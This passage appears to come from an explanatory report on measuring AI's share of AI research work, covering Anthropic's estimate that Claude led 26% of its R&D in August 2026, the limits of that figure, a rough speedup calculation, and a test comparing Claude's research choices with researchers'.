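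AI companies also have evidence from their own use of the models. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised this work. According to Anthropic's post, the figure was below 1% in February, and the estimate relies on ratings by its own models.

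This kind of estimate covers the messy tasks that benchmarks leave out, and it shows what people hand over to a model. But it depends on what counts as "leading" and on how well one model can judge another's part in a project. It can also rise because a company reorganises its work around the model. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, whereas anyone with enough money can rerun a public benchmark on a new model.

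Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't make research a quarter faster. If the 26% were a share of working time, Claude did it instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude takes time to do its work and needs supervision, but it also helps with the other 74%. The estimate is at least consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

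A third type of measure tests research judgement directly. Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the result rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, but describes this both as matching the human's judgement and as picking a better step. The first would mean that Claude is learning to choose as the researchers do, and the second that it has passed them on these decisions, though someone still had to judge which step was better.
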